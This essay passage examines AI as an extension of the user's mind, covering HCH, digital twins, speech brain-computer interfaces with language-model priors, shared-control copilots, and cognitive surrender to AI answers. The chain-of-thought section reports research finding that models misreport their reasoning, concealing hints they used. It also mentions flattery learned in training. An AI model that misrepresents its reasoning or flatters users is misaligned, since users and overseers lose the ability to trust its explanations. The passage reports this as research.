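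The other proposal, from 2016, is called *HCH*, for "humans consulting HCH". A person has a machine that answers each question exactly as that person would if they had the same machine to consult. The person is therefore consulting a copy of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. Christiano thought this was the best precise definition of someone's enlightened judgment then available, though he said it had plenty of problems.

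HCH works when each copy answers what it can and splits the rest into easier questions. The patient might ask how many women in 1,000 have the disease, how many of those test positive, and how many healthy women test positive. Copies of her answer 10, 9 and 89. She then only has to compare the 9 with the total of 98 women who test positive, so no copy needs to know Bayes' rule.

But HCH only helps if the person thinks to split the question. If the patient is sure that the answer is 90%, she won't consult anyone, and neither will her copies. HCH multiplies the time a person can spend on a problem, but it doesn't remove a mistake that they never think to question. It can also run forever if every copy passes the question on unchanged. When questions lead back to themselves, the definition may allow several answers, some of them bad.

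Nobody can run an endless tree of copies, but *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a related method that can be trained. Called iterated amplification, it builds a training signal for hard problems by combining solutions to easier ones. It was meant for supervising powerful AI, where any sensible person could be the human in the tree. Fidelity requires that human to be the user, so it depends on how well a model can predict one individual.

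### How well models predict a particular person

Researchers have tested this with *digital twins*, which are language models given a large amount of information about one real person and asked to answer as that person would. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the most encouraging results. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also took surveys and played economic games for real money. In the latest version, Claude Opus 5.5 uses this material to predict their answers, which it hasn't seen, to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. The participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, which shows how consistent their own answers are.

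| Prediction based on | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic details only | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with a smaller model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Personal information clearly helped here, while demographic details alone did little better than giving everyone the most popular answer. Personal information didn't help with the economic games, where the simulations predicted people's choices no better than the average choice did. The simulations also behaved more like ideal profit-maximisers than the participants did, and richer information didn't change this.

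*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports much weaker results. Its twins drew on each person's answers to more than 500 questions from the public dataset Twin-2K-500. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that twins had reached 71.7% accuracy on that dataset's held-out questions, or about 88% of people's consistency with their own answers. Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. They scored accuracy by how close the twin came on the answer scale, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. The full twins averaged 0.748, twins given only demographic details 0.746, a model told nothing about the person 0.734, and random answers 0.629. Across people, the correlation between twins' and humans' answers was about 0.20, compared with 0.15 for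 twins given only demographic details.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) explains how a twin can look accurate while capturing little that is specific to its human. It separates each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's departure from the average. In all four datasets, predicting the average beat the language model. Where people had answered the same questions twice, 61% of the variation in their departures was stable rather than noise, but the model's predictions accounted for only about 5% of the variation. Most of the stable part was specific to particular questions, such as liking jazz more than most people do. Models recovered about a tenth of that part, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%.

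Differences between the studies partly explain their conflicting findings. Park and colleagues scored exact matches, used a newer model and asked mostly about social attitudes, on which an interview or a related survey answer is often informative. Ahn and colleagues likewise found that twins predicted support for policies much better than answers to other questions. A personal model therefore seems to need information relevant to the question. More conversation may not supply it, since deleting 80% of each interview lowered Park and colleagues' score by only 2.3 percentage points.

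A twin could mispredict the patient's answer in either direction. If it predicts what people typically answer, it will say 90% even for the rare user who gets such problems right. If the tendency towards excessive rationality extends to probability, it may say 9% for a user who would say 90%. She would then get the right number, but only because the model is good at probability. The twin would have failed to predict her answer, and it wouldn't have corrected her reasoning.

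### Matching answers without matching reasons

Suppose two students both answer 9%, one by working it out and the other by remembering the figure from a lecture. A model that predicts 9% for both is correct but doesn't distinguish between them. If the prevalence rises to 10%, the first student will say 53%, while the second may still say 9%.

Kim and Boggust (2026), in *What People Almost Did*, point out that a simulation of people can reproduce their behavior without capturing their reasons. One pregnant woman misses an automated health call because she shares a phone, and another because she distrusts the caller. A simulation can reproduce both missed calls without showing which woman a more trusted voice would help. Kim and Boggust propose checking whether a simulation's stated reasons match those that people in the same situation would give, but they leave open how to measure the match.

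Early attempts suggest that models are poor at reproducing people's reasoning. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) predicted people's reactions to product concepts from the reasons behind them. People's own reasons worked best, and reasons written by a language model often made the predictions worse. The model tended to repeat a product's intended selling points even for respondents who had rejected them. In *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026), models justified design choices with general ideas such as clarity, while people more often mentioned specific differences and their own feelings.

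Matching a person's reasoning matters more when an AI extends her mind than when it is used for a survey, where a pollster may need only her answer. A user who thinks with an AI will build on its reasons. If those reasons aren't hers, she may go wrong at the next step even though she would have given the same first answer.

### Whether stated reasoning is the real reasoning

Current models often write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before answering. Comparing this text with the user's own reasoning may not be enough to check fidelity. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that the text may not describe what the model actually did. They consider a chain of thought a faithful explanation only if its steps affect the answer, the answer depends on them, it leaves out no critical cause, and the reasoning is sound.

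Models don't always describe their own reasoning accurately. Chen and colleagues slipped a suggested answer into the prompt. When the models used it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Lindsey and colleagues looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with a kind of lookup table for sums of roughly that size, but when asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one.

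These are older models, and Barez and colleagues note other researchers' warning that tests with planted hints can overstate the problem. The gap also varies with the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) recounts that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, but that a model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) likewise links the causal role of the written steps to the task's difficulty.

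The AI's stated reasons may therefore differ from the user's, and its actual processing may differ from its stated reasons. The second difference does little harm in the medical calculation. Because the problem is a textbook one, a model might recall "9%" first and write the derivation afterwards, but the count still follows from the patient's figures, and she can check it herself.

The biopsy question is different because no calculation settles it. The AI might list four considerations that are all true and important to her, but choose them because something in her message suggested she hoped to avoid the procedure. She could check each one, but she couldn't see why others were missing. Fidelity is harder to establish when the AI helps the user weigh considerations than when she can verify that a conclusion follows.

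### An AI that disagrees

An AI that aims at corrected reasoning will sometimes have to contradict its user, often when she isn't expecting it. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) tested 30 physicians and 56 students on eight problems like the patient's and asked how certain they were of each answer. Between 65% and 93% of participants got each problem wrong. On a scale from −4 (confidently wrong) to +4 (confidently correct), the average was −0.73, and the physicians did not score significantly better than the students. The sample was small, but the results suggest that people who need correcting may feel no need to ask for it. A model that learned to flatter in training would leave their errors uncorrected.

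Part of a person's mind can contradict what the person currently believes, as ordinary memory often does. If Otto felt sure that the museum was on 54th Street, his notebook would be useful because it lists the address as 53rd. The correction would still be his own, because he had already accepted what the notebook contains. The AI's 9% is also the patient's own, because it comes from the patient's figures.

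Other disagreements don't have this standing. If the AI tells her that screening does more harm than good, it may be right, and she may be glad to hear it, but it has introduced its own premise. In Hernández-Orallo and Vold's notation, that is the contribution of a colleague (A + E) rather than of an extension (A[E]). Some cases fall in between. If her prevalence figure is out of date and she generally defers to good medical evidence, a newer figure departs from her premises but is consistent with her standards. An AI can distinguish these cases by telling her whether it is drawing out what she already believes or adding something new.

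How the AI disagrees with its user also matters. Feufel and colleagues gave 577 medical students one problem stated in percentages and another stated as counts of people. Without training, 36% solved the first and 68% the second. The problems also differed in subject, so the format may not explain the whole difference, but earlier research also found that counts help. After an hour's training, the figures rose to 64% and 89%. An AI that restates the patient's numbers as counts gives her a good chance of reaching 9% herself, so that she doesn't have to trust the AI's answer over her own.

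Some people will look at the count and still say 90%. If the patient explains that she also has symptoms, she has added a premise, and the AI should redo the calculation. If she has no explanation, her own figures still support 9%, and the AI stays faithful to them by telling her so. But the message to her sister is supposed to express what she thinks, so the AI can write it with her figure and tell her separately that it believes the figure is wrong.

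## Brain-computer interfaces that complete what the user means

Nobody can directly compare what a user was thinking with an AI's version of it, but brain implants for speech come unusually close to allowing this. Researchers show a paralysed person a sentence, the person tries to say it, and a computer turns the resulting brain activity into text. Because the researchers know the intended sentence, they can count the mistakes. They usually measure these with the *word error rate*, which is the number of words someone would have to insert, delete or replace to recover the intended sentence, divided by that sentence's length. This shows how closely the text matches what the person is trying to say now, but not whether it matches what they would say on reflection.

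### From brain activity to a sentence

A man whom researchers call T15 has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that has left him paralysed and very hard to understand. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, report that he used a speech implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. It works in four steps:

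1. As he tries to talk, 256 electrodes record activity in the part of his brain that controls speech movements.
2. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates how likely it is that he is attempting each of the 39 phonemes (speech sounds) of American English.
3. A language model combines these estimates with statistics about which words tend to follow which, and the likeliest words appear on a screen.
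4. When he finishes, a larger language model rescores the candidate sentences. The computer can then read out the winner in an imitation of his old voice.

The language models are needed because brain activity doesn't reliably identify single sounds. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) recounts an experiment in which a simple classifier, given one second of another participant's brain activity, picked the right phoneme only 62% of the time. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* describes the earlier version of T15's system, in which brain activity was the only input. Anything the language models added therefore came from their training text, which other people had written.

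The decoder has to decide how far to trust each source, and the usual rule is:

score of a word ∝ (neural evidence for the word) × (prior probability of the word)^α

The prior probability is how likely the language model considers the word at that point in the sentence, regardless of what the electrodes recorded. The weight α controls how much the prior counts. In 2015, *Brain-to-text* in effect set α to 1, which gives Bayes' rule, the same rule that gave the 9% figure for the patient with the positive test. *Generalizable spelling using a speech neuroprosthesis*, a 2022 trial, assumed that the prior was too strong and reduced its weight, tuning the value on recordings set aside from the rest. *Decoding the decoder* (2026) also ranks candidate sentences partly by a language model's score.

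### Lute or flute

Suppose a man tries to say that he used to play the lute. The neural evidence favours "lute" over "flute" by 3 to 1, but people write about flutes far more often, so the prior favours "flute" by 20 to 1.

- **With α = 1**, the scores are 3 for "lute" and 20 for "flute". The screen shows "flute", by a margin of nearly 7 to 1.
- **With α = 0.3**, the prior's advantage shrinks to 20^0.3, or about 2.5. The scores are 3 and 2.5, and "lute" wins narrowly.

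The result flips when α is about 0.37. The man's brain activity is the same on either side of that value, so a setting that an engineer chose beforehand determines which instrument he played.

The higher weight could still be right. If he talks about flutes 20 times as often as lutes, and the 3 to 1 is accurate, there is an 87% chance that he meant "flute". But the 20 to 1 describes people in general. If he was a professional lutenist, a prior based on his own past sentences might favour "lute", and the language model would then be contributing evidence about him. Even a personal prior would make most of its errors when he said something out of character, and a listener who heard "flute" would have no reason to suspect an error. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Neurons to Conversation* that language models can hide weak neural signals behind common phrases, which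 is worst for unusual names, passwords, jokes and poetry.

Sankaran, Moses and colleagues (2023), in *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses*, defend using a language model to decode speech. Decoding is so inaccurate without one that adding it brings the output closer to what the user intended, so restricting it wouldn't necessarily give the user more control. They limit this defence to "autocorrect", where the model corrects what the user has attempted to say. With "autocomplete", the model supplies words the user hasn't attempted yet, which may increase speed but reduce the user's control. They would let users choose the balance, and note that accuracy might matter more than speed in legal testimony.

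Some brain-computer interfaces already autocomplete. *MindChat* (2025) prompts a language model with the conversation so far and the first letters of a word to get five possible words and two complete utterances. The user might sincerely mean the one they pick, but it would be odd to call it a transcript. Khajehnejad and colleagues conclude that a system "becomes a co-author" when it paraphrases or predicts what comes next.

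### Copying sentences and speaking freely

Most trials have measured how well people can copy prompted sentences. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, went beyond attempted speech and decoded inner speech, the words people say only in their heads. The table compares their results with those of other trials. The 2021 and 2023 figures come from the two reviews already mentioned.

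| Trial | People | What they did | Vocabulary | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 sentence decoder | 1 | Attempted speech | 50 words | 25.6% |
| *Generalizable spelling using a speech neuroprosthesis* | 1 | Silently spelled with code words | 1,152 words | 10.5% |
| 2023 text-and-avatar system | 1 | Silently attempted speech | 1,024 words | 25.5% |
| Kunz and colleagues | 3 | Inner speech | 50 words | 14–33% |
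| Kunz and colleagues | 2 | Inner speech | 125,000 words | 26–54% |
| Card and colleagues | 1 | Silently attempted speech | 125,000 words | 3.5% |
| Card and colleagues | 1 | Attempted speech with voice | 125,000 words | Under 1% |

The tasks and participants differ, so the rows don't form a clean ranking. A language model can also make a decoder look better than it is. *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface* describes a Mandarin system whose language model learned from the same predefined sentences that the experiment used, which made the right sentence much easier to guess. Khajehnejad and colleagues therefore want researchers to report results with and without the language model. *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity* (2026) found that a decoder could produce meaningful text, letter by letter, without an external language model.

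In the 2022 trial, the median share of wrong characters rose from 6% when the participant copied sentences to 15% when he composed his own. One possible reason is that he answered questions with fragments such as "going out" and "summer time", which are normal in conversation but fit the language models badly.

T15 produced 183,060 sentences of his own at an average of 56 words per minute, compared with about 7 through his interpreters. The researchers didn't know what he was trying to say, so he rated each sentence himself, and was supposed to mark it correct only if every word matched. By his ratings, 53% were completely correct at once, he corrected another 13%, and 26% were mostly correct. If errors fell at random and were as frequent as when he was silently copying, about two thirds of his sentences, which averaged about 11 words, should have been perfect. Speaking freely therefore seems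 harder, although the decoder also changed during those months. Card and colleagues likewise found that accuracy was less consistent in conversation.

One sentence came out as "the computer is taking that attention and turning it into words". T15 marked one word as wrong, presumably "attention" for "intention". The error is easy to miss because the sentence still makes sense. If he had missed it and confirmed the sentence, the system could have learned the error, since it retrains itself on sentences he has confirmed.

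In September 2026 the company Paradromics announced that the first person with its fully implanted device had also gone from copying to choosing her own words. She answered open-ended questions and spoke to her grandchildren by phone.

### Speech that the user never meant to send

Inner speech is less tiring than trying to move a paralysed mouth, and the participants in Kunz and colleagues' trial preferred it. But the researchers found that inner speech looks like a weaker version of attempted speech in the motor cortex, and that a decoder trained only on attempted speech could pick up some of it. When two participants silently counted coloured shapes, a decoder produced numbers that tended to rise as the count went on, though nobody had told the participants to count in words. When participants were asked to think about something, such as a favourite film quote, the decoder produced mostly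 gibberish and no intelligible sentences.

A perfect transcript of a thought the user never meant to say would have a word error rate of zero and still fail the user. Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards. For implants that decode attempted speech, they trained the decoder to label inner speech as silence, which worked on recorded data. For implants that decode inner speech, they kept the output off until the user silently said "chittychittybangbang", a phrase unlikely to come up by accident. In 79 of 80 trials with one participant, the system correctly identified whether she had used the keyword. The researchers supplied the sentences for those trials, so the results don't show how well the safeguard works when the user's mind wanders.

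The editorial *The ethics of speech ownership in the context of neural control* distinguishes control over whether the system outputs speech from control over the wording. The keyword gives users the first kind of control, but it doesn't help the lutenist, who wants to speak and gets the wrong word.

### Steering with a copilot

Movement implants can work without any guess about the user's goal. In *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control*, a man with paralysed limbs flew a virtual quadcopter through rings using decoded finger movements, and in tests of finger control he reached 76 targets a minute. When the signal is weaker, designers may use *shared control*, in which an AI guesses the goal and helps to steer. A simple version blends the two commands:

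output = (1 − b) × user's command + b × AI's command

At b = 0 the user has full control, and at b = 1 the AI does. Designers can let b rise as the AI becomes more confident in its guess.

If the AI's guess is right, the blend smooths out a shaky signal. But suppose a woman wants the icon to the right of her cursor, the AI guesses the one above it, and both commands have the same maximum speed. With b at 0.3, the cursor veers upwards by about 23 degrees. She can compensate by aiming about 25 degrees below her icon, but this slows the cursor to 63% of full speed. With b at 0.5, she can stop the upward drift only by pushing straight down, which halts the cursor. Above 0.5, the cursor goes up whatever she does. A better copilot would treat her resistance as a sign that it had guessed wrong and lower b, but resistance is hardest to recognize in the users who need the most help, because it may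 look like noise.

The weight b plays much the same role as α does in speech. *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs*, a 2024 review, accordingly discusses language models in speech implants as a form of shared control. The cursor has the advantage that the user can see a blended movement veer off course and resist it, whereas a speech decoder outputs either "lute" or "flute" without showing how close the choice was.

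In 2025, Lee and colleagues tested an AI copilot with an interface that reads brain activity from outside the skull. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports that healthy participants hit cursor targets 2.1 times as fast with the new system, and a paralysed participant 3.9 times as fast. The paralysed participant could complete a task of picking up and placing objects with a robotic arm only with the copilot's help, and then succeeded 93% of the time. That is a large practical gain, but success on a set task is a poor measure of how faithfully the copilot follows the user's intentions, because an arm that ignored the user and did the task by itself would score even better. A harder test would have users choose goals that the copilot rates as unlikely.

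T15's system uses this kind of help sparingly. It nudges his gaze pointer towards nearby buttons, and when he practises with the cursor, it gives less assistance as his control improves.

### What users say about control

Users disagree about whose actions these are. *Consent in flux* quotes interviews with people who had used brain-computer interfaces. One, Nicole, said of a robotic arm that "it became my arm". Another said they got cross with themselves after a wrong command for not having concentrated properly. T15 stopped imagining hand movements to move the cursor and relied on what he called "intuition".

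Other users felt much less in control. All seven participants in *Motor imagery-based brain-computer interfaces*, who used a headset rather than an implant, reported only partial or low control, and one credited "an algorithm or an artificial intelligence". *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* cites some users who feel alienated and others who see themselves as active operators. Better performance may explain part of the difference.

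These reports mostly concern movement, and there is less evidence on how users feel about decoded speech. In 2023, Sankaran and colleagues knew of no research that had designed a speech implant with its prospective users. Feeling in control is also different from being in control. *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum* argues that whether something counts as a user's action depends on the user's intention, not on how the action feels. Someone who blames themselves for every error could easily mistake a language model's substitution for their own slip, and someone who feels at one with the device may be less inclined to check it.

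### When there is no target sentence

T15 knows what he was trying to say, but a chatbot user often doesn't. A woman who types "write something kind to Sam, his father died" has an occasion and a feeling, but may not have a sentence in mind. Her request takes the place of the neural evidence, and the model's training supplies the prior. Because the request is so short, the prior determines almost all of the message. If the message comes out in stock phrases, nobody can count those as errors without an intended sentence to compare them with.

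Her approval is also weaker evidence than T15's ratings. T15 compares the text with a sentence he has just tried to say, but she has only a rough sense of what she wanted, and reading the draft may already have changed that sense.

The inner-speech problem applies more directly to an assistant with a memory. A user thinking aloud may say that she is tired of her job. The assistant can store her words exactly and still be wrong to treat a passing mood as a settled view. Asking her before saving the remark would serve roughly the same purpose as the keyword.

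Some of the remedies that Khajehnejad and colleagues propose for implants would also suit a chatbot, which could offer alternative wordings, make changes easy to undo, and mark which parts of a draft came from the user. Researchers could also recreate the copying task by giving people a definite opinion to convey and an unusual reason for holding it, then checking whether the AI's draft includes that reason. The content has to be something the model would be unlikely to predict, since an assistant that writes what most people would say will pass any test made of ordinary opinions. Researchers could also tell the model the occasion without the user's remarks, to see how much of the draft it would have written for anyone.

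## Seeing through the AI versus checking its output

Catching an AI's mistakes always depends on someone looking at its output. But people who use a tool well tend to stop noticing it, and many designers treat that as a sign of success. This effect, called transparency-in-use, is therefore the goal most likely to interfere with the others when an AI is designed as an extension of its user's mind.

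### The hammer and the cane

The idea of seeing through a tool goes back to the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who wrote in 1927 that a skilled carpenter focuses on the job, not the hammer, while the hammering goes well. If the hammer breaks, the carpenter has to think about it. In 1945 Maurice Merleau-Ponty added the example of a blind person's cane. A beginner notices the cane pressing against her hand and infers that she has reached the kerb, while an experienced user feels the kerb directly.

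Andrada, Clowes and Smart, in *Varieties of Transparency*, call this *transparency-in-use*, the kind a clean window has. They distinguish it from *reflective transparency*, which lets the user look into a tool, as into a watch with a glass back, and examine how it works and what it does. Reflective transparency covers a system's algorithms and training data, and the energy and labour behind it. It also covers the tool's effects on its user, such as whether years of satellite navigation have changed how well a driver finds her own way.

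A tool can have either property without the other. Facebook users read their friends' posts without noticing EdgeRank, the algorithm that picks which posts they see, but they can't see how it chooses and can do little to change it. Some industrial decision-support systems are probably the reverse, open to inspection but laborious to use. Google Maps can offer both at different times. A driver needs directions she can follow without thinking about the software, but when she plans the trip she may want to know why it prefers one route. Andrada and colleagues think a tool can combine the two, though probably not to a high degree at the same moment.

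A chat assistant resembles EdgeRank more than the industrial system. Its prose is easy to read, so the reader's attention goes straight to the subject, and very little on the screen explains why it gave that answer.

### Wheeler's argument against AI that disappears

Wheeler (2018), in *The reappearing tool*, argues that this combination gives designers a reason not to build AI as part of people's minds:

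1. A tool becomes part of someone's mind only if it disappears from their attention in use.
2. A system that learns its categories from data will sometimes sort the world in ways its user would reject.
3. People don't check a tool that has disappeared, so some of those judgements will steer them unnoticed.
4. If the tool is part of the user's mind, its judgements count as the user's own, and other people may judge the user for them as they would for any unconscious belief.
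5. Designers therefore have reason to keep such a tool noticeable, which by step 1 means not building it as an extension.

Wheeler's evidence for step 2 is a 2013 experiment on a neural network that had learned to recognise cars. The researchers altered some pictures so slightly that people couldn't see the difference, and the network no longer classified them as cars. Because the pictures were made to fool the network, the result doesn't show how often a network goes wrong in ordinary use. But an AI can also make errors in ordinary use that its user can't see. An assistant that summarises a long email thread may leave out the one remark its user would have thought important, and the user sees a clear summary with nothing obviously wrong.

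Wheeler accepts that users will notice some mismatches in time, and he doesn't object to simple tools that they stop noticing. He assumes step 1 without defending it. If step 1 is false, the worry about unchecked judgements still holds, but it supports making tools noticeable and no longer counts against extensions.

### Whether an extension has to disappear

Smart, Andrada and Clowes, in *Phenomenal Transparency and the Extended Mind*, reject step 1. A mechanic can establish that a piston is part of an engine without asking what anyone experiences. If being part of a mind also means being a working part of a mechanism, experience shouldn't decide what is part of a mind either. Some researchers have argued that spiders have extended minds, and nobody can find out whether a spider's tools disappear from its attention. If Otto noticed his notebook every time he used it but otherwise behaved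 as before, the notebook would explain his trip to the museum just as well.

They also think Wheeler has cause and effect the wrong way round. Suppose someone is doing long multiplication on paper and the pen breaks. The pen stops being part of the calculation because it no longer writes, not because the person now notices it.

The best defence of the transparency requirement reinterprets it. Naeem argues in *Phenomenal transparency and the boundary of cognition* that an extension must be transparent in how the person employs it, but that the person can still be aware of it. A scientist watching her own brain activity on a monitor is thinking about her brain, but she is also thinking *with* it in the usual way. A tool is opaque in Naeem's sense when the person has to use facts about the tool to do the task, as when a novice with a cane works out where the kerb is from the pressure on her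 hand. This matters because attending to facts about the tool makes it an object in the world, outside the person.

Naeem has more trouble with Tetris, where players look straight at the shapes they are rotating. Naeem replies that the game supports two processes. Players rotate a shape transparently to see whether it fits, then attend to it to slot it into place. Naeem admits that only further experiments could confirm this.

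On Naeem's account, a user who reads an assistant's answer and thinks about the museum is using the assistant transparently, but if she thinks "these systems often get opening hours wrong" and looks the hours up, she is using it opaquely. Whether the check removes the assistant from her mind depends on the version of the extended mind thesis, though neither result gives her a reason not to check. If what counts is how she is generally disposed to use the assistant, an occasional check makes no difference, just as someone who usually cycles to work can sometimes take the bus. If the mind grows and shrinks from moment to moment, as Wheeler believes, the assistant stops being part of her mind during the check and becomes part of it again afterwards.

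Clark's work supports both seeing through a tool and checking it. In a passage Wheeler quotes, he and two co-authors wrote that mind-extending tools should bypass slow, deliberate attention. In 2015 he added that the more Otto thinks about his notebook's reliability, the less it works like memory. Yet the extended cognitive hygiene he now recommends would surely have to include habits of checking. As with Oliveira's maintainability, people can do both by trusting individual answers and auditing the tool from time to time. That works well for a notebook, whose entries stay the same. But an assistant composes new answers, so an audit shows only how reliable it tends to be on questions like the ones checked.

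### How often people catch a wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with a total of 1,372 participants to test how people respond when an AI is sometimes wrong. They registered their predictions in advance. Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions prompt quick wrong answers. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents, but it costs 5.

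Participants with access to the AI had a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o beside each question. They could use it as much or as little as they liked, and they typed in their own answers. Hidden instructions made the AI give the correct answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. It gave a short explanation with each answer and presented the wrong ones confidently.

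The first experiment had 359 participants, 121 of whom had no AI. The others opened the chat on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they adopted 92.7% of the AI's correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. In the third, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they were right. In both experiments, everyone had the AI for all but one question, which served as the comparison.

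| Experiment | Correct without AI | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| 2, 30 seconds per question | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| 3, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| 3, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

For the second experiment, the two AI columns cover only people who opened the chat on at least two questions, which makes the AI's influence look larger than in the other rows. People who opened it on fewer than two questions scored about the same whether the AI was right or wrong.

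Access to the AI also made people more confident. In the first experiment, people with access rated their confidence at 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for people without it, even though about half of the AI's answers were wrong. Confidence wasn't reliably lower among people who happened to receive more wrong answers. In the third experiment, which asked about confidence after every question, people were about as sure when the AI was wrong as when it was right. They were still more likely to be correct on the questions where they felt surer.

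Pay and feedback helped people reject more of the wrong answers they had asked for (42.3%, up from 20.0%) and accept slightly more of the correct ones. But people also did much better without the AI, and the gap between the last two columns of the table narrowed only from about 38 percentage points to 36.

Across all the experiments, people who trusted AI more were more affected by its errors. People who enjoy effortful thinking and people who did well on a short intelligence test were less affected.

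### Surrender or ordinary deference

Shaw and Nave use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own intuition and deliberation. When people consulted the AI and it was wrong, they gave its answer 73.2% of the time, and Shaw and Nave count each of these cases as surrender. People overruled the AI and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and overruled it but still answered incorrectly 7.1% of the time.

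A sceptic can say that people treat any confident adviser this way. If a colleague who is good at puzzles says that the ball costs 10 cents, many people will write down 10 cents. Copying every answer from the AI would also have worked slightly better than working alone, since the AI was right about half the time and people on their own were right 45.8% of the time. Averaging the two AI columns for the first experiment gives about 51%, so even this unreliable AI helped a little overall. Most participants probably expected the AI to do better.

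Shaw and Nave agree that surrender is "not inherently irrational", and they designed their third experiment partly to distinguish it from deference. If people defer to the AI according to how accurate they believe it is, they should defer less after learning about its errors. Participants did reject more of its wrong answers, but they also accepted more of its correct ones, which they wouldn't have done if they had only lost trust in it. They seem to have started working out the answers themselves, which suggests that participants in the other experiments could have caught many of the errors but didn't try.

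This evidence is good but not decisive. The participants who received feedback were also being paid, and a sensible person who defers will take more care when mistakes cost money. No group received the same answers from a human adviser, so we can't tell whether people defer more to an AI than to a person. The experiments also recorded participants' answers but not their reasoning. More than half of the people without an AI got the questions wrong, and the AI's wrong answers were the tempting ones. Someone who thought hard, reached the tempting answer and then found that the AI agreed would be counted as having surrendered, so the 73.2% figure overstates surrender. But shared mistakes can't explain why accuracy dropped from 45.8% to 31.5% when the AI was wrong, so the AI did mislead some people who would have answered correctly alone.

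On both readings, the user's accuracy comes to depend on the AI's, but the two readings suggest different remedies. People who defer sensibly need accurate information about how reliable the AI is, while people who surrender their judgment to it need a reason to think for themselves.

The hidden instructions determined which answers were wrong, so it matters less that GPT-4o is an old model and that current ones rarely miss puzzles like these. Outside the laboratory, better models make deference more reasonable, but their remaining errors reach users who have had little reason to look for them.

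The experiments also count against a simple version of Wheeler's remedy, because they show that people can fail to check a tool even when it is in plain view. People had to open a chat window and type a question to use the AI, and in the first experiment they still adopted four out of five of its wrong answers.

### Remembering whose idea it was

A user who doesn't check an answer immediately could still check it later, but only if she remembers that it came from the AI. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested this kind of memory with 184 people. Participants thought of five short ideas for each of several problems, such as how to deal with plastic waste in the ocean, and then wrote a sentence about each idea. A chatbot helped with the ideas, the sentences, both or neither. A week later, participants saw 40 of their own sentences mixed with 20 they had never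 seen, and said which they recognised and whether they had used AI for the idea and for the sentence.

People remembered the source of an idea best when they had done everything themselves. Their odds of getting it right were 86% lower when the idea was theirs but they had written the sentence with AI, and 95% lower when they had come up with the idea with AI but written the sentence alone. The drop in accuracy is somewhat smaller than the drop in odds. For example, if someone was right 90% of the time about their unaided work, 95% lower odds would mean being right about 31% of the time. When people had used AI for both steps, they did better than in these mixed cases but still worse than when they had worked alone. They also overestimated how well they had done, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

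A person using a chatbot may still think of some ideas unaided, and the experiment would count those ideas as made with AI. Some of the "errors" may therefore be people correctly remembering that an idea was theirs. This probably can't explain all of the confusion, because people were also worse at remembering the source of ideas they had thought of without AI if they had used AI for the sentence.

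Cases that mix seeing through the AI with checking its output most resemble extended thinking. A user who puts the AI's suggestion in her own words does what a good translator does with a machine's draft, but she is also the user most likely to forget where the suggestion came from.

People benefit from remembering whether they saw something happen or heard it from a neighbour, because the two sources aren't equally reliable. For the same reason, a user benefits from remembering which ideas came from an AI that makes different mistakes from her own. A defender of the extended mind might welcome her forgetting. Nobody remembers which part of their brain produced an idea, so forgetting that the AI produced it could be a sign that the AI has become part of her. But if she later learns that the AI was giving bad advice about a medicine, she needs to know which of her beliefs about the medicine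 to reconsider.

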